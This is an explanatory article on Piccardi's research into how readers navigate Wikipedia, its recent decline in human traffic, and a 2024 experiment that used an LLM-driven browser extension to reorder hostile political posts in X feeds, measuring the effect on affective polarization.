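After finishing his thesis, Piccardi surveyed the field with West in a handbook chapter, *Navigating Knowledge* (Piccardi and West, 2025). They divide a visit into reaching Wikipedia, moving around in it and leaving. To explain much of what readers do, they use information foraging theory, which compares people looking for information to animals looking for food. In this theory, people follow a "scent", the signs that a path will lead to what they want, and go elsewhere when it fades.

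Piccardi and West think two findings support this account. Readers stop following links at low-quality articles, and they click on references more often in such articles. Both findings fit the idea that dissatisfied readers look elsewhere, but the researchers call for studies that combine the logs with qualitative work on what readers intended. Earlier surveys suggest this could be useful, since people who said they were bored moved quickly through many articles, while those who wanted to learn about a subject spent longer on a few.

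The chapter also describes how Wikipedia and search engines depend on each other. Search engines supply about 78% of the visits that start outside Wikipedia, and Wikipedia's articles help Google answer its users' questions. Piccardi and West warn that information panels and AI summaries in search results might satisfy people before they reach Wikipedia.

### Changes in readership since 2021

The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen roughly 8% from the same months of 2024. According to Pew Research Center, the Foundation believes chatbots and AI summaries in search results are an important cause. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* reports that Marshall Miller, a product director at the Foundation, also mentioned social platforms. The Foundation fears that fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers and donors, according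 to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

The measured size of the fall depends on how well the Foundation can recognize bots. Around May 2025, it noticed unusually high traffic that looked human but came from bots designed to avoid detection. It improved its filters and reclassified the March through August traffic, and the decline appeared in the revised figures. If similar bots went unnoticed in 2024, the real fall would be smaller. Pew Research Center counted more than 88 billion page views by nonhuman visitors in 2025.

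The findings about how people reach Wikipedia are the most likely to be out of date. In March 2021 many readers used a search engine both to reach Wikipedia and to get from one article to the next. In both cases, a summary above the search results can now answer their question before they open an article. Daily reading patterns may also have changed, if people now ask a chatbot about schoolwork or technical topics during the day but still read about films on Wikipedia at night.

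The finding that most sessions contain one article is more secure. If the English edition lost 8% of its 2021 page loads, and every lost visit was a quick look at a single page, one-page trees would still make up about 74% of the total, down from 78%. A larger loss over several years would matter more, but measuring it would require new logs because the Foundation deleted the originals long ago.

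## Reordering political posts on X

To test whether a feed changes its readers, researchers have to alter it for some of them and not others. Until recently only the platforms could do that, and they seldom work with outsiders. Even when they do, the platform may later change so much that the findings no longer apply, as Tucker and Allen (2025) point out in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, a commentary that *Science* published alongside Piccardi's study of X.

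The study is mainly about affective polarization, or dislike of people who support the opposing party rather than disagreement over policy. Researchers who worked with Meta during the 2020 election had found no evidence that this dislike changed when people got a chronological feed or saw less from sources on their own side. In their 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues argue that these changes to the feed are too diffuse. They suspected that a particular kind of hostile post increases polarization, so they moved only those posts within the feed.

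### Which posts count as hostile

The team took its definition from Voelkel and colleagues, who had tested 25 ways of reducing eight attitudes that threaten democracy whichever party holds them. Together the eight are "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity", or AAPA:

- partisan animosity: dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices: willingness to give up democratic principles for partisan gain
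- support for partisan violence: willingness to use violent tactics against the other side
- support for undemocratic candidates: willingness to ignore democratic practices to get one's own side elected
- opposition to bipartisan cooperation
- social distrust: distrust of people in general
- social distance: unwillingness to have personal contact with the other party's supporters
- biased evaluation of politicized facts: skepticism of facts that favor the other party's view of the world

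Chenyan Jia, Michelle Lam and colleagues had already turned these definitions into questions for an LLM. According to Piccardi and colleagues, the LLM's answers matched those of trained annotators about as closely as the annotators' answers matched one another, and using its scores to rank a fixed feed in the lab reduced polarization. The X experiment applied the same idea to people's own feeds as they read them.

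For each political post, the LLM answers eight yes-or-no questions, one per factor. A post counts as AAPA if it gets at least four yeses. This invented post would probably qualify: "The other party are traitors. Lock up their leaders, never make a deal with them, and don't believe their jobs figures." It expresses animosity, support for undemocratic practices, opposition to cooperation and biased evaluation of facts. Another invented post, "The senator's tax plan is a disgrace and will close rural hospitals, so call her office today", might get only one yes, in which case it would keep its place in the feed. The yes would be for biased evaluation, because the LLM's instructions extend that factor to posts that take a side on a controversial issue.

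A post can also reach four factors without threatening democracy, because animosity, distrust, social distance and biased evaluation are enough. These four tended to appear in the same posts, while the factors concerning undemocratic practices, violence and candidates formed a separate cluster. Many of the posts that the team moved may therefore have been contemptuous of the other party rather than antidemocratic. Before the intervention began, about a third of the political posts that participants saw were AAPA, and these made up 10.6% of everything in their feeds.

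### How the extension moves a post

Piccardi's extension works in Chrome or Edge on a desktop computer. When someone opens X's algorithmic "For You" feed, X sends a batch of about 35 posts. The extension intercepts the batch before the browser displays it and passes it to the team's server. There, a small language model, which had an F1 score of 0.91 on 300 posts labeled by people, picks out the political posts. Only those go to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answers the eight questions. The server then sends back the edited batch, and the browser displays it as if it had come straight from X.

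This takes about three seconds when the feed first opens. The server puts the control groups' posts through the same process and then returns them in their original order, so a slow feed doesn't reveal who is getting the treatment.

The LLM receives only text, including quoted posts and the headlines of linked articles, so it would not detect a hostile picture with a harmless caption. Some hostile posts might also go undetected when the LLM is slow, because the server records a "no" for any answer that takes more than eight seconds.

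To lower a post, the server multiplied its position by its AAPA score and by ten, then moved it down that many places. A post in fourth place with a score of five would drop 200 places. Participants viewed 158 posts a day on average, and half of them viewed 94 or fewer, so few would have reached it. Exposure to AAPA posts fell by 91% compared with the control group.

"We didn't remove anything," Jia told Northeastern University, mentioning concerns about censorship. Anyone who kept scrolling would eventually find the posts, but for someone who reads only the top of the feed, the effect is close to removal.

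Raising exposure to hostile posts was harder because the team could not search all of X for them. Instead, the team took them from the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning. The server randomly chose one of the 100 highest-scoring posts from the past 24 hours that the participant had not yet seen, and inserted it at a random place in the batch. This half of the experiment therefore added posts to participants' feeds, rather than just reordering what X had selected.

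The team has released the code, and Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe the approach in their practical guide, *Reranking Social Media Feeds*.

### The 2024 experiment

Between July 7 and August 14, 2024, the team recruited American adults who used X and identified as Democrats or Republicans. It admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, a requirement that 73% of those screened met. Participants received $20 for completing the study. This was a tense part of the presidential campaign, marked by the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race, as ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* notes.

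Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in a trial that reduced exposure to AAPA posts and 529 in a trial that increased it. Each trial had its own control group. Everyone saw their normal feed for three days, and then the treatment groups saw the altered feed for seven.

The team measured affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, on which participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Participants answered before the experiment and again the day after it ended, so the final survey measured any effect that remained a day later. Short surveys in the feed itself, which looked like posts with a yellow background, measured immediate reactions. In the reduced-exposure trial, the survey appeared just after the place where X had put a hostile post, so the control group had just scrolled past that post but the treatment group had not.

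The table gives the preprint's estimates of the difference between each treatment group and its control group, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Reduced exposure | Increased exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth toward the other party, day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth toward the other party, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
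| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

The final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science* in November 2025. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reported that both shifts in warmth exceeded 2 degrees.

Neither trial changed how calm or excited people felt, and the differences in anger and sadness were no longer detectable in the final survey. In the preprint, the team also tested whether participants' own views had changed on the other seven attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and found no significant change after correcting for the number of tests. The intervention changed how people felt about the other party, but there is no good evidence that it made them more or less democratic.

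The two trials had effects of about the same size, which is odd because the first moved an average of 85 posts per person per day down the feed, while the second added only 11 and raised exposure by 23%. The added posts may have had more effect because they were among the most hostile available. But the confidence intervals are wide, so the true effects could easily differ in size.

### Effects on use of X

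In the preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how often people opened X, how long they stayed, or the share of posts they liked or reposted. People with reduced exposure spent 42.2 minutes a day on the site, compared with 46.8 in the control group, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The published analysis seems to have found a small drop in use. According to ScienceBlog, the reduced-exposure group spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although it engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts it did see. A feed could therefore look just as engaging when measured by likes per post, even if people were reading less of it.

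In the three days before the intervention, participants liked 4.6% of the AAPA posts they viewed, compared with 5.2% of other political posts and 4.3% of nonpolitical posts. If X ranks posts by likes, these rates would lead it to favor political posts over nonpolitical ones, but not AAPA posts over other political posts.

### Objections and replies

The confidence intervals for the final survey nearly touch zero, so the lasting effect on warmth could be tiny. With intervals that wide, a true effect of 2 degrees would reach statistical significance only about half the time, and estimates that narrowly pass the test tend to be too large. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because feelings moved in the expected direction in both trials, both in the final survey and in the surveys in the feed, whose intervals are further from zero. All four results are unlikely to have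 come out that way by chance.

The team responds to complaints about the effect's size by saying that 2 degrees equals about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, makes the same comparison in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* and calls the shift meaningful. The comparison implies that national feelings cool by only about 0.7 degrees a year, so it reflects the slowness of the national trend as much as the strength of the treatment. The national change has also lasted, but nobody knows whether the experiment's effect persisted beyond the week.

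Becker (2025) argues in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?* that small shifts become large when a platform applies them to millions of people for months or years. That would be true if the effect kept growing, which a one-week trial cannot test. Piccardi and colleagues make the more modest point that a platform using their ranking would apply it all the time, so it would matter less if the effect of one week wore off. People might still get used to the ranking.

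The sample was also limited to people who used X in a web browser and were willing to install an extension, Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo told Science Media Centre Spain. Two-thirds of participants were Democrats. To correct for some of this, the team included an analysis in the data and code for *Reranking partisan animosity* (2025) that reweights participants to match Pew's estimates of X users' party, education and race. Reweighting can't make up for the absence of people who read X only on their phones.

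Piccardi and colleagues detected no difference between the parties. But only 425 Republicans took part, spread over four groups, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The treatment also differed slightly by party, since 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds were AAPA, compared with 29% in Democrats'.

Quattrociocchi adds that a heated campaign probably made people more sensitive to hostile posts. The team acknowledges this limitation and calls for tests in calmer periods and other countries.

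The experiment is less open to the objection that participants guessed its purpose and gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% said they had noticed nothing. The team also trained a model to predict from participants' comments whether they had been in a treatment or a control group, and it did about as well as chance.

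The second trial raises an ethical question because it deliberately showed people posts that made them angrier and sadder. A university review board approved it, and the participants had consented to changes in their feeds. The researchers argue that they added no risk because the posts were already circulating on X. That argument is hard to accept in full given their results, though the harm seems to have been mild and brief.

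### Comparison with other feed experiments

Gayo Avello thinks the study directly challenges the Meta experiments of 2020. Quattrociocchi thinks it helps explain them, because changing which sources people see has little effect, while changing how much hostility they see does have an effect. Tucker and Allen lean toward the second view. The Meta experiments changed general features of the feed, such as its order, whereas Piccardi's team worked on individual posts. X in 2024 also had looser moderation than Facebook and Instagram did in 2020. Since the experiments tested different changes on different platforms, their results can both be right.

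A third approach is to test X's own algorithm as a whole. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. This is better evidence of how X's algorithm affected users, but it does not isolate the effect of hostile posts as Piccardi's experiment does.

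The closest comparison is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a much larger project led from the University of California, Berkeley. Stray, Baker and colleagues published its results in 2026 in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, and their many coauthors include Bernstein and Saveski, Piccardi's collaborators on the X study. The researchers again used a browser extension and randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users to a control group or to one of five alternative algorithms. Each algorithm changed the posts on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, for six months around the 2024 election.

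On average, the new algorithms reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations, which is very little. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, according to the project's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. That figure is not directly comparable with Piccardi's 2 degrees, because a gap can also shrink when people cool toward their own side. Even so, six months of treatment produced nothing like the large cumulative change that Becker's argument would suggest. The average covers five algorithms, so one of them may have done better than the rest.

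The effects on use were small and varied by platform. People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. So a less polarizing feed does not necessarily drive people away from X, regardless of the results of Piccardi's smaller trial.

X has also changed its feed since these experiments. In August 2026 its former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the algorithm had been showing people more ragebait because it counted angry replies as a sign of interest. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports Bier's claim that a change in July, which gave much more weight to replies on friends' posts, had cut ragebait roughly tenfold. If he is right, an extension would now have fewer hostile posts to move. Because of this sort of problem, Tucker and Allen called for repeated experiments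 on several platforms instead of relying on any single study.

### Piccardi on who should control the feed

Piccardi wrote *Down-ranking polarizing content lowers emotional temperature on social media* for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. He argues that there are many options between a feed that maximizes engagement and one in plain chronological order, depending on what the designers want the feed to achieve. Platforms can now use LLMs to recognize polarizing posts, so he thinks they no longer have a technical excuse for ignoring them.

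But he does not want to leave the matter to the platforms. He says independent researchers urgently need ways to test new rankings under realistic conditions. He also points to growing interest in letting people choose the principles that guide their own feeds. He cites two research systems as examples, Alexandria (a library of values) and Bonsai (which reranks feeds), and sees Bluesky and X moving in the same direction. His own 2026 papers on values and feeds are part of this effort.

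In the X experiment, the researchers, not the participants, decided which eight attitudes to look for and how far to move the posts, and most participants never noticed the change. The experiment did not test whether people would choose such a feed and keep it on. Given control over the ranking, someone who enjoys attacks on the other party might well ask for more of them.

Piccardi acknowledges that several aims may have to be balanced, including personal values, cultural context and user control. He plans to study the long-term effects of reranking and to try rankings meant to improve mental health and life satisfaction.
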